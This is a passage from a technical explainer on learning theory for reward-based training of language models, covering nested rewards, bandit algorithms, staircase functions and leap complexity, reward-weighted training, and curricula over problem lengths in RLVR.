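- The squared error from noise is about N/n, because each piece receives only n/N observations.

The two are equal when N is about n^(d/(2α+d)), which gives a squared error of n^(−2α/(2α+d)). With α = 1 and 1,000 observations, the squared error is 0.01 in one dimension and 0.32 in ten dimensions.

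For a nested reward, the learner has to do this for about ρ^(−1/γ) stages on each of M prompts, and the relevant variations have a size of about ρ. Regularised regret is roughly the squared error divided by ρ, so the total is about

ρ · N^(−2α/d) + M · ρ^(−1/γ) · N/(n · ρ)

where N is now the number of pieces per stage. Choosing N to balance the two terms gives the large-budget rate in Theorem 3.

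With one prompt, γ = 2, α = 1, one dimension and ρ = 0.1, a million observations give a regret of about 0.0005, ignoring constant factors. In ten dimensions, it is 0.026. Halving the regret takes 2.8 times as many observations in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten.

For the matching lower bound, Nishikawa and Suzuki construct a reward whose Gibbs policy spreads its probability about evenly over roughly ρ^(−1/γ) stages. They add small bumps with random signs to each of these stages. The bumps do not overlap, which limits how much a learner can find out about the signs as a whole from one query. If the bumps are small enough for the query budget, any learner gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average.

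The two rates differ at the border between the regimes. With γ = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the border lies near 100,000 observations, where the first rate gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.01. The rates differ because regret compares the learner with the best penalised policy, which may fall short of the highest reward by about ρ^(1−1/γ), here 0.1. Once the learner has resolved every stage that this policy uses, the deeper stages no longer add to its regret.

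### What the Transformer critic has to represent

A nested reward has infinitely many stages, but the critic only has to represent a few at a time. At each iteration, almost all queried prefixes follow the correct path until shortly before the current depth. The distance from that point to the current depth grows only logarithmically with problem size.

On these prefixes, the average reward is a sum of a few smooth functions, one for all the older stages together and one for each recent stage. Stages deeper than these average to zero because of A4.

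The proof constructs a Transformer that computes this sum:

1. Attention copies the prompt's stored information to the position where the network produces its output.
2. Further attention layers read the relevant bits of the prefix, one bit per layer.
3. Ordinary network layers compare those bits with the correct path and compute where the prefix lies within each cell.
4. Small subnetworks evaluate the smooth functions, and the network adds the ones that apply.

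The parameters of this constructed network contain the correct path, which the learner does not know. The network shows that the class of allowed networks includes an accurate critic. The learner searches the whole class for the network with the smallest squared error on the batch.

The error of that best-fitting network is the sum of two terms, the squared error of the most accurate network in the class and roughly the size of the class divided by the number of observations. Nishikawa and Suzuki measure size by the logarithm of how many networks are needed so that every network in the class is close to one of them. This logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A larger class can represent the reward more accurately, but it needs more data to rule out networks that fit the noise.

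### Why sharing one critic costs extra

The algorithm uses the same critic for all M prompts. The fitting guarantee bounds the critic's average squared error over all queried prefixes, but the exploration argument holds only if the critic accurately scores every prefix that the algorithm updates. An updated prefix may account for only about 1/M of the data, so its squared error can be about M times the average.

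The extra cost follows from this conversion:

- The average squared error has to be about M times smaller than the error allowed on one prefix.
- To represent the smooth functions that accurately, the network needs about M^(d/(2α)) pieces for each of them.
- With M prompts, the number of parameters grows like M^(1+d/(2α)).
- Dividing by the smaller permitted error adds another factor of M, which gives M^(2+d/(2α)), or M^ζ.

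Suppose there are 100 prompts and a billion observations, with γ = 2, α = 1 and one dimension. The lower bound would allow a depth of about 25 stages and a regret of about 0.04. Theorem 3 guarantees only about 6 stages and a regret of 0.16. With 1,000 prompts, the theorem applies only with at least 32 million observations.

Nishikawa and Suzuki prove no upper bound for a range of regularization strengths between those these two bounds cover, although the algorithm can still run there. In the example with 100 prompts, this range is from about 0.0016 to 0.025, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first bound applies below the range, where the penalty is small enough, and the second applies above it, where the budget is large enough to resolve every stage that matters at temperature ρ. For a fixed number of prompts, the range is only a logarithmic factor wide.

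The large-budget rate depends on M, not M^ζ, because the final fit only needs a small average error. The larger factor, M^ζ, affects how much data the learner needs before that rate applies.

Nishikawa and Suzuki leave open whether a separate guarantee for each prompt could remove the extra factor. In their model, the reward of one prompt contains no information about another, so sharing a critic across prompts cannot help. Real math problems have theorems and methods in common, so a shared critic could need much less data than the bound suggests.

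### What the theorems assume

Theorem 3 concerns the number of reward observations, not the difficulty of training. It assumes that the critic is perfectly fitted and that the learner can sample exactly from the Gibbs policy of its current score. A language model trained for a limited number of steps would only approximate that policy.

Besides γ, the learner is given the smoothness α, the limits on steepness and zoom depth, and a bound on the noise, but not the exact zoom depths.

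The paper has no experiments, so it does not show how large the constants are in practice or how training errors would change the result. These problems affect the lower bounds less, because a learner that trains imperfectly cannot beat the best possible learner. The lower bounds still depend on the nested reward being a good model of the task.

### Earlier methods that zoom in on a maximum

The idea of sampling more finely where rewards are high predates reward training for language models. It comes from continuum-armed bandit problems, where a learner chooses from a continuous range of options and receives a noisy reward for each choice. Similar options usually have similar expected rewards.

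The simplest method places a fixed grid over the options and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on the grid points. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*, study the zooming algorithm, a better method that adds grid points where observed rewards are high. Its total regret over t rounds grows like t^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the zooming dimension. This dimension describes how many small regions are needed to cover the options that are nearly as good as the best. It can be much smaller than the dimension of the whole space, and it is zero for a reward that falls in proportion to the distance from a single peak.

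Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, organise the search as a tree of regions. Their algorithm, HOO, gives each region an optimistic estimate of its best reward:

average reward + √(2 · ln n / T) + ν · rʰ

T is the number of observations in the region after n rounds, and h is the number of splits of the space made to reach it. The second term accounts for noise, and the third accounts for variation inside the region, shrinking by a fixed factor r at every split. The algorithm also uses the estimates of smaller regions to tighten those of larger ones, and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest estimate.

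If the reward has finitely many highest points and the learner knows how smoothly it falls away from them, a version of HOO has total regret of about √n after n observations in any number of dimensions, though the constant grows exponentially with dimension. If the learner assumes too much smoothness, HOO can stay near a local peak for a very long time.

Later methods work even when the smoothness is unknown. *Bandits attack function optimization* (2026) describes SOO, which Munos introduced in 2011 for rewards without noise. SOO splits promising regions at several depths at once, because each could contain the maximum under some degree of smoothness.

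*Stochastic Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization* (Valko, Carpentier and Munos, 2013) extends this to noisy rewards with StoSOO, which tests each region several times before splitting it. For a large class of functions, the final choice after n evaluations falls short of the maximum by at most about log²(n)/√n. In a test on a function with many peaks, StoSOO did as well as a competing method given the better of two descriptions of the function's smoothness.

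### What staging adds to the bandit problem

HOO's guarantee does not cover nested rewards because it requires the possible loss inside the region around the maximum to shrink by a fixed factor at every split. In a nested reward, that loss shrinks only like a power of the depth. With γ = 2 and a zoom depth of 8, eighty halvings resolve ten stages and leave a possible loss of about 1/10, before constants. If the loss had shrunk by 10 percent per halving, it would have fallen to about 0.0002.

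If we try to repair HOO by letting the third term in its estimate shrink at the slower rate, the number of regions that could still contain the maximum grows exponentially with depth, and the zooming dimension becomes infinite. An optimistic learner has to keep checking mediocre regions because any of them might contain a high peak.

A nested reward removes most of this uncertainty. Later stages exist only inside the correct cell, so no region outside it can contain a hidden peak that makes up for the missed stage. This is why a polynomial rate is possible even though the reward has new structure at ever smaller scales.

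Bubeck and colleagues point out that choosing one of the n tested options at random gives an expected regret of at most the total regret divided by n, so the rates can be compared directly. For the zooming algorithm, this bound is about n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the zooming dimension. The weak-regularization rate for a nested reward has the same exponent when d = 3/(γ − 1). A nested reward with γ = 2 therefore needs about as many reward observations as an ordinary bandit problem with a zooming dimension of 3, however many dimensions the response space has. With γ = 1.1, the equivalent zooming dimension is 30.

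An earlier lower bound in this literature had already used something close to a nested reward as a worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues describe its payoff as flat at some distance scales and very steep at other, much smaller ones. They call the example contrived and look for better results on gentler problems. Nishikawa and Suzuki instead treat structure at many scales as a normal feature of reasoning tasks, and add assumptions that let a learner follow it.

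Bandit methods like theirs also usually look for one best option, while a regularised policy has to give suitable probabilities to many good responses. The critic has to learn a single function that covers all regions and prompts, whereas HOO stores separate statistics for each region.

However, the newer algorithm is closer to HOO than to StoSOO in the prior knowledge it requires. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) notes that HOO and its successor HCT both assume known smoothness, while StoSOO removes this requirement but adds a logarithmic factor. Nishikawa and Suzuki do not examine whether a learner could similarly manage without knowing γ, which nobody would know in advance for a real set of math problems.

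## Which staged functions neural networks learn by gradient descent

The observation counts above assume that training finds the best-fitting critic. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error on the current examples. Gradient descent can stay far from the best fit for a very long time, even with plenty of data. Theorists have studied this difficulty since 2021 for staircase functions, which resemble nested rewards.

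The inputs are lists of d variables, each +1 or −1 at random. The target function depends on only a few of them, and the network has to learn which ones. Any such function can be written as a sum of products of variables, with a coefficient for each product, called its Fourier expansion. For example, the function that equals 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, and 0 otherwise, is 1/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 + x₁x₂/4. The coefficient of a product is the average, over all inputs, of the function times that product.

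### Staircases and leaps

The functions x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three variables and have the same degree, but the second is much easier for a network to learn. The extra terms reveal one variable at a time. Three definitions describe this, each more general than the last:

- **Staircase property.** Every product of two or more variables in the expansion contains another product from the expansion with exactly one variable fewer. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced this condition.
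- **Merged-staircase property.** The products have an order in which each one brings in at most one variable that no earlier product contains. This version comes from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*.
- **Leap.** This is the smallest number L for which the products have an order where each one brings in at most L new variables. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, use it to measure how hard a function is. A leap of 1 is the same as the merged-staircase property.

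| Function | Staircase? | Merged staircase? | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | No | Yes | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | No | No | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | No | No | 3 |

In the second row, the last product has no three-variable product to build on, but the single variables have already revealed everything it contains.

### Why an easy term helps with a harder one

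A two-layer network computes many weighted sums of the inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and adds up the results using a second set of weights. Each unit that computes one of the first sums is called a neuron. Before training, a typical first-layer weight is about 1/√d in size.

If the target is x₁x₂x₃, the gradient on a neuron's weight for x₁ is roughly proportional to the product of its weights for x₂ and x₃, which is about 1/d for d input variables. With 100 input variables, that is about 0.01, and for a target that multiplies ten of them, it is about 10⁻⁹. Random variation between examples easily hides such a small gradient, so training has to take tiny steps for a long time before the right weights stand out.

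With the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first term produces a gradient on the weight for x₁ that does not shrink as d grows. Once that weight is large, the term x₁x₂ produces a strong gradient on the weight for x₂, and the last term then does the same for x₃. This is an implicit curriculum, like the one for the policy gradient on the bit ladder.

### The conjectured training time

Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that training a network on a function with leap L takes about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, each on a new example. One step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total time is about d^max(L, 2). The conjecture leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows.

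For targets of degree 6 with d = 100, this gives the following numbers of examples. The last column is for linear methods, which adjust only the weights on a fixed set of features.

| Target | Leap | Network trained by gradient descent | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 6 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₆ | 1 | 100 | 1 trillion |

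Adding one intermediate term reduces the network's count by a factor of a million. It does not help linear methods, because their features are fixed during training and the highest degree determines their count.

### How much of the conjecture has a proof

For a leap of 1, the 2022 paper proves that the merged-staircase property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to d. The proof applies to very wide networks and a fixed number of relevant variables. The property is only nearly sufficient because training fails on some symmetric functions that have it, although these exceptions occur with probability 0 when the coefficients are chosen at random.

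For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved the step count for Gaussian inputs and targets in which each term contains all the variables of the previous term. The proof uses a modified form of training that finishes the first layer before starting the second and keeps the first-layer weights within fixed limits. Under these conditions, the first layer finds all the relevant variables in about d^(L−1) steps. The proof that the second layer then fits the target covers a narrower set of functions, mainly sums of plain products.

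They also proved a lower bound for algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages. For inputs of +1 and −1, the complexity of such an algorithm grows at least like d^L, which matches the conjecture when L is 2 or more. This suggests that the difficulty measured by the leap isn't specific to one training method. But the lower bound doesn't strictly apply to gradient descent that uses one example at a time, because individual examples can contain information that is lost in noisy averages.

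The assumption of a fixed number of relevant variables matters a lot for staged rewards. For example, a function that adds up 50 single variables and one product of 25 of them has a leap of 1, because the single variables reveal all 50 relevant inputs. The network still has to learn which 25 of the 50 belong in the product, and Abbe and colleagues warn that such a step can be hard when the number of relevant variables is large.

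### Training curves with steps

In the first experiments, Abbe and colleagues used the same settings to train a five-layer network with 30 input variables separately on the product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ and on the ten-term staircase that ends in that product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no real progress on the product alone. When they measured the Fourier coefficients of the network's output during training, the terms of the staircase appeared in order of length.

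In a later experiment, the 2023 paper used 100 variables and a target with four terms:

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

These terms bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. A two-layer network with 300 neurons learned them one after another. Its error stayed almost constant for long periods, then fell quickly each time the network found a new group of variables. The first term took roughly d steps, the next two roughly d³ each, and the last roughly d⁴, or 100 million. This was ordinary training of both layers at once, which the proof does not cover.

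The theory predicts how these times grow with d, but not when a particular network's error will fall. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, propose a simple equation that does. It replaces all the network's weights with one number aᵢ for each relevant variable and one number b for each term. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian variables, the loss is

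½(1 − c₁ · b₁ · a₁)² + ½(1 − c₂ · b₂ · a₁a₂)²

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the network's nonlinear function and on how much each input varies. The four numbers start small or at zero and follow the gradient of this loss. The gradient on a₂ is proportional to a₁, so learning the first term speeds up learning the second.

Turnbull and colleagues compared the equation with two-layer networks trained on staircases of one, two and three terms. The networks' error fell in one step per term, at roughly the times the equation predicted. This is surprising, because the equation comes from a different model that treats all neurons alike, and no rigorous argument connects it to the real network. Individual neurons did specialise in different variables during training. This barely affected the error for simple staircases, but the equation's predictions were less accurate for some other targets.

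The equation also shows that the order of learning depends on more than the leap. Terms in a variable that varies little have a smaller constant, so the network learns them later. Two terms of the same degree can also take different amounts of time to learn. All else equal, a product of two variables takes about 1.4 times as long as the corresponding quadratic function of one variable.

### Hierarchies that need a deep network

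Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, extend staircases so that a new term can combine several earlier terms instead of adding one variable. With eight variables, an example has three levels:

1. The pairs x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈.
2. The products x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, each of which combines two pairs.
3. The product of all eight variables, which combines the two products from the second level.

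Term length doubles at every level, so 1,024 variables need only ten levels. This function has leap 2, but the conjecture about leaps does not apply because the function uses every variable.

Ren and colleagues train a network one layer at a time. Each layer tests combinations of a few terms found by earlier layers and keeps those that appear in the target. This avoids searching through all possible long products. The training time is polynomial in the number of variables, the depth, the number of terms and 1/κ, where κ is the size of the smallest nonzero coefficient.

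A network with a fixed number of layers, smooth nonlinear functions and weights that are not too large cannot even represent this function well as the number of variables grows. Its root-mean-square error is at least 1/4 on a target whose typical size is 1. A hierarchy of terms can therefore require depth as well as a good order of learning. The training method is simplified and adjusts single coordinates, so ordinary training of a deep network may behave differently.

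### Why fixed data are enough for a staircase

In all of these results, the inputs come from one fixed distribution, so no policy has to move towards the right region. Fixed data are enough because each term of a staircase affects the target on every input. The product x₁x₂x₃ is always +1 or −1, so each example contains some information about it, whether or not the network has learned x₁.

The difficulty is therefore mainly computational. Suppose the target is a single product of three variables out of 100. There are 161,700 candidates, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 27 examples, the correct product is almost always the only one left. By the conjecture, gradient descent needs about 10,000 new examples to find it. If gradient descent can reuse examples, Abbe and colleagues expect the number to fall to about d^max(L/2, 1), which is 1,000 here.

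With a nested reward, by contrast, even unlimited computation cannot recover a stage from examples outside its cell. The stage's Fourier coefficients are small because each one is an average over all inputs, and the stage is zero outside its cell. No coefficient can be larger than the stage's height times the probability of the cell. In one dimension, with a zoom depth of 6, one random response in 262,144 lands in the fourth stage's cell, so none of that stage's coefficients can exceed 0.000004 times its weight.

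### The staged bit ladder as a sum of products

The staged bit ladder shows how misleading a small leap can be. Let xᵢ be +1 if bit i is correct and −1 otherwise. The i-th point of the reward is then

(1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 ⋯ (1 + xᵢ)/2

Multiplying this out gives every possible product of the first i variables, each with coefficient 2⁻ⁱ. A product whose last variable is xⱼ appears in points j to k, so its total coefficient is

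2⁻ʲ + 2^(−(j+1)) + … + 2⁻ᵏ = 2^(−(j−1)) − 2⁻ᵏ

With two bits, for example, the reward is 3/4 + (3/4)x₁ + (1/4)x₂ + (1/4)x₁x₂. An unknown target string changes only the signs of the coefficients.

Every single variable appears in the expansion, so the leap is 1 however many bits there are. The same is true of the other two payoffs:

| Function of ten variables | Leap | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of each term that contains x₁₀ |
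|---|---|---|---|
| Additive ladder | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staged ladder | 1 | 0.999 | 0.00098 |
| Outcome-only ladder | 1 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The leap counts how many new variables a term brings in, regardless of the size of its coefficient. Leaving out coefficient size makes little difference when the function stays fixed and only the number of irrelevant variables grows, because the coefficients are then constants, but it makes a large difference when the number of stages grows. In the ten-term staircase, the last term accounts for a tenth of the function's variance, while in the staged ladder, the 512 terms containing the tenth bit together account for 0.025 percent of the variance.

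The existing guarantees do not rule this out, because they depend on the size of the coefficients. In the 2021 theorem, training time is polynomial in the number of terms and in M, where every nonzero coefficient lies between 1/M and M. For the staged ladder, the number of terms is 2ᵏ and M is also about 2ᵏ, so the guaranteed training time is exponential in the number of bits. The result of Ren and colleagues has the same limitation.

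The coefficient of a single bit is exactly twice the gradient on that bit for an untrained policy, as calculated earlier for the bit ladder. Detecting the tenth bit from its average correlation with the reward therefore takes the same 2 million random strings as before. Fitting the earlier bits first reduces this number. If the network already predicts everything that depends on the first nine bits, and the rewards have no noise, the remaining error is so small that about 512 strings are enough. No fitting method can avoid this wait, because it takes 512 random strings on average to find one whose first nine bits are correct. For the twentieth bit, it takes 524,288 strings on average to find one whose first nineteen bits are correct.

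Sampling from an improved policy changes the expansion. If the policy always sets the first nine bits correctly, the reward becomes 9.5 + 0.5x₁₀, and the coefficient of the tenth bit rises from 0.00098 to 0.5. On-policy sampling could therefore make a critic easier to train, as well as providing more informative data. The staircase theorems do not establish this, because they assume a fixed input distribution.

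### Training a reward model on weighted data

One way to imitate this change without collecting new data is to give high-reward examples more weight during training. Higuchi and colleagues analyse this for a single-index reward model. Each input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers that represents a prompt and response, and its reward is

r(x) = s(θ · x)

Here θ is an unknown vector of length 1, and s is an unknown polynomial that is bounded above. The reward depends only on one combination of the d numbers. A network has to find the direction θ before it can learn the shape of s, so learning has two stages even though the reward has only one.

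For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials take the place of products of variables. The first four are u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and u⁴ − 6u² + 3. Any polynomial s is a constant plus a sum of them, and two numbers describe how hard the direction is to find:

- The information exponent is the lowest degree of a Hermite polynomial in this sum. For a reward that consists of one Hermite polynomial, it is the same as the leap.
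- The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any fixed transformation of the reward can produce.

For example, let s(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), which has two peaks of height 6 at u = ±√3. Its information exponent is 4, so training on the plain reward takes about d³ steps, or a million for d = 100. Squaring s lowers the exponent to 2, because s² contains the second Hermite polynomial. No transformation can lower it to 1, because s has the same value at u and −u. The generative exponent is therefore 2, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to d.

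Exponential weighting brings in the square automatically. If y is the observed reward and training weights each example by exp(y/β₁), the main part of the gradient depends on

y · exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

The number β₁ acts as a temperature. The second term contains the useful signal, whose strength is proportional to 1/β₁. The number of steps required is proportional to the inverse square of that strength, so when the temperature is already high, doubling it makes learning take about four times as long.

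Higuchi and colleagues prove that this works for any fixed temperature above a threshold that does not depend on d. If p is the generative exponent and I is the lowest power of the reward that reaches it, a constant fraction of the neurons begin to align with θ after about

β₁^(2(I−1)) · d^max(p−1, 1)

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Reaching an alignment of 1 − ε then takes about β₁^(2(I−1)) · d/ε² more steps. In the example, p and I are both 2. The theorem covers a two-layer network whose second layer stays fixed during this phase, and it keeps only the leading part of the gradient.

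### Why the temperature should not fall too early

A low temperature concentrates the weight on a few examples. At β₁ = 0.1, an example that scores one point above all the others in a batch of 1,000 gets more weight than the other 999 combined.

A single example gives little information about the hidden direction. With d = 100, the part of an input that is irrelevant to the reward has length about 10, while the relevant part has length about 1.7 near a peak of the example function. Averaging over many inputs cancels the irrelevant parts. If one input dominates the average, the network moves mostly in a random direction.

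This is the reason Higuchi and colleagues give for keeping β₁ above the threshold until the network has found the direction, though they do not prove that training fails below the threshold. A very high temperature also causes problems, because the weights become almost equal and the useful signal fades. An earlier analysis from 2025 required the temperature to grow with the logarithm of d, but the newer theorem does not.

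Once the first layer has found the direction, training can freeze it and fit the second layer at a lower temperature β₂, which is also the temperature of the final policy. This has a cost too. If the reward falls away from its highest peaks quadratically, the part of their error bound that comes from limited data is proportional to

β₂^(−1.375) · T^(−1/4)

where T is the number of examples in this phase. Lowering β₂ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this part by about 24, and compensating for that would take about 316,000 times as many examples. A further factor, which measures how well the weighted data cover the final policy's responses, can also change. The bound becomes worse still if the weights come from an earlier reward model instead of the observed rewards, because that model may give most of the weight to responses it has overrated.

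Nishikawa and Suzuki's reason for lowering the temperature gradually was error in the reward estimate. The single-index result adds a second reason, that the network may not yet have learned the features it needs. But weighting cannot replace on-policy sampling when a stage is rare. In the example function, about 9 percent of random inputs lie within 0.25 of a peak, so the data already contain many good examples. For a twenty-bit ladder, a thousand random strings will almost certainly not include the target, and weighting cannot add it.

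### Rewards that are smooth in some places and sharp in others

The single-index model has one hidden direction and a polynomial shape, but a reward can also be nearly flat over most of the space and change quickly in a few small regions. Besov spaces are classes of functions that allow this uneven smoothness. *Inference-time Alignment with Rewards in Besov Spaces* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) uses them to study how well a reward model can guide a pretrained model while it generates responses.

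Neural networks provably can outperform linear estimators on such rewards. For example, suppose the reward is zero on the line from 0 to 1 except for a triangular peak of width 0.001. A linear estimator that divides the line into equal pieces needs at least about 1,000 of them to pick out the peak, because the pieces are fixed before training. A network can represent the peak with three neurons, because training can move them to where the peak is.

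The paper also analyses an algorithm that alternates between sampling from the current policy and refitting the reward model, and proves that these repeated updates reduce regret, especially when the reward has local structure. In the example, only about 10 of 10,000 uniform samples land on the peak. If those are enough for the next policy to place half of its responses there, about 5,000 of the next 10,000 samples land on the peak, and the network can learn the peak's shape much more precisely.

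This reward has no hidden stages, so the second batch refines an estimate of something already detectable from the first. The later paper on nested rewards uses the same loop to reach stages that are not detectable from the first batch. It also replaces the fully connected network with a Transformer and no longer needs to smooth the reward estimate before using it to update the policy. The earlier paper has no lower bound that matches its regret rate, so another method might still improve that rate.

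## Learning when only the last stage pays

Repeated sampling and refitting work for these rewards because even the first batch contains some reward. An outcome-only reward gives a weak policy almost nothing to learn from. On the bit ladder, for example, each extra bit halves the starting gradient on every bit. Yet language models learn to solve long problems from a reward for the final answer alone, partly because they train on many problems at once, including short ones.

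The bit ladder shows why short problems help. Suppose each attempt comes with a length drawn at random from 1 to 10, and earns one point only if every bit up to that length is correct. Each of the ten tasks has an outcome-only reward. If the policy sets the bits in the same way for every length, the average reward over the ten tasks is

(p₁ + p₁p₂ + … + p₁p₂⋯p₁₀)/10

This is exactly a tenth of the expected staged reward. The gradient is also a tenth of the staged gradient, so the policy learns the bits in the same order. For this policy, putting the stages inside one reward function is therefore equivalent, on average, to spreading them across a set of tasks of rising difficulty.

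The equivalence requires all ten lengths. Once the first bit is certain, the gradient on the second bit is about 0.05 with all ten lengths, but only about 0.0005 if the set contains just lengths 1 and 10.

### The state-tracking task

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in a small transformer. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker.

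In this task, the prompt gives a starting state and a list of L transitions, and the model has to work out the final state. For example, a state could be an arrangement of five objects, and each transition a rule for rearranging them. The model writes down the state after each transition, but the reward depends only on the final state, and is 1 if that state is correct and 0 otherwise. The theory assumes that applying the transitions in a different order, or repeating some of them, almost never leads to the correct final state.

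The transformer has one attention layer, which selects a transition from the prompt, and a second network, which applies that transition to the current state. The second network already performs single steps almost perfectly and stays frozen, so training only has to teach the attention layer which transition to select at each step. At first, the layer attends equally to all L transitions.

### The critical length

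Suppose there are d possible states. If the attention layer puts a fraction a of its attention on the right transition, the correct next state gets a weight of about d^(C·a), where C measures how strongly the frozen network responds to its input. Each unrelated state gets a weight of about 1. The correct state stands out from the roughly d unrelated ones only if C·a is greater than 1. Before training, a is 1/L, so the correct state stands out at that point only if L is less than C.

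With d = 100 and C = 5, an untrained model given three transitions almost always applies one of them, and it picks the right one about a third of the time. Given 15 transitions, it chooses the correct next state about 3 percent of the time, and more than half the time it chooses a state that no listed transition leads to.

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, succeeds for every length from 2 to C. The trained model's reward is close to 1, and its attention layer puts nearly all its weight on the right transition at each step. For lengths above 2C, the untrained model's reward is about 1/d, no better than guessing, and the gradient is at most about d^(−Ω(L)), so it shrinks exponentially with length. The gradient stays this small until the attention scores have moved noticeably from their starting values. Neither result covers lengths between C and 2C.

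These theorems assume that training follows the exact average gradient, so their results are in training steps, not reward observations. A real training run would also need enough attempts to distinguish this tiny gradient from the random variation between attempts.

Supervised training on the same model avoids this problem because it gives the model the correct previous state at every step and corrects the next one immediately, so each step has its own gradient. Huang and colleagues prove that this training succeeds for lengths up to any fixed power of log d. The difficulty therefore comes from the reward and not from the transformer, which can represent the solution in both cases.

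### How progress passes between lengths

Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. For a problem of length L, the model's success rate is approximately Δᴸ, apart from lucky guesses, and the gradient is proportional to

Δᴸ · (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny while the model often makes mistakes, because one mistake usually spoils the answer. The second approaches zero once the model makes almost none. The table gives the product for three lengths:

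| Δ | Length 5 | Length 15 | Length 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At Δ = 0.5, only the shortest problems provide a useful gradient. Training on them improves the attention layer, which all lengths share, so Δ also rises for the longer problems until they provide a useful gradient too. This is an implicit curriculum, like the one on the staged bit ladder.

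The transition is harder than the table suggests. At any given moment, Δ is lower for longer problems because they contain more transitions that compete for attention. If the next length is much greater, the attention layer has to become extremely precise before the longer problems provide a gradient. By then, the model makes almost no mistakes on the shorter problems, so their gradient has nearly vanished.

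Huang and colleagues calculate how long this takes when each length is R times the one before and training draws all lengths equally often. They call a length visible when its reward reaches 0.01 and mastered when its reward reaches 0.99. The plateau is the time between mastering one length and the next one becoming visible:

- If R is a moderate constant of at least 2, the plateau lasts at most about d^(CR/(C+R) − 1).
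- If R grows with d, the plateau lasts about d^(C−1).

Both are multiples of the longest length divided by the step size, without logarithmic factors. Once a length becomes visible, the model masters it within a time roughly proportional to that length, in the same units. When the gaps are large, the reward therefore stays near zero for a long time and then jumps.

For d = 100 and C = 5, the first bound is about 56 for R = 3 and 6,800 for R = 7, and the second bound is 100 million. The theorems describe what happens as d grows, so they don't determine whether a ratio of 7 with 100 states counts as moderate or large, but they do show that the time needed to cross a gap rises steeply as the gap widens. Adding intermediate lengths creates more plateaus, but their number grows only logarithmically with the longest length, so the total time still falls.

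### Experiments with mixed lengths

Huang and colleagues first tested the small model on a task with 96 states. When they trained it separately on problems of length 5, 15 and 45, it learned length 5 almost perfectly, but its reward on the other two stayed nearly flat. When they trained it on all three lengths together, progress on each length led to progress on the next. When they mixed only lengths 5 and 35, a ratio of 7, the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

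For convenience, the experiment used transitions that give the same result in any order, although the theory excludes them. They allow some shortcuts, but according to the paper, the effect of these shortcuts is small at these lengths.

They then trained two openly available language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, to multiply two N-digit numbers. A response earned a reward only if the final product was exactly right. Each run lasted 1,000 updates and used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

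With a single value of N, the smaller model exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 updates for three and four digits but stayed at zero for five digits throughout the run. The larger model learned four, five and six digits and generalized to numbers of up to nine digits.

The mixed sets for the smaller model contained either all lengths from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9. For the larger model, they contained either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. With the smaller gaps between lengths, longer numbers became learnable one after another, and accuracy on the longest ones eventually rose. With the larger gaps, there were long plateaus, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

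The comparison is clearest for the smaller model, because both of its sets end at nine digits. The larger model's wide-gap set also contains much harder problems, so the gap is not the only difference between its sets. The wide gaps also correspond to digit ratios of only 1.5 to 2.5, which would count as moderate in the theory. So the experiments support the general claim that gaps slow learning, but they do not test the formulas for the plateaus.

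### Shorter tasks and shorter hints

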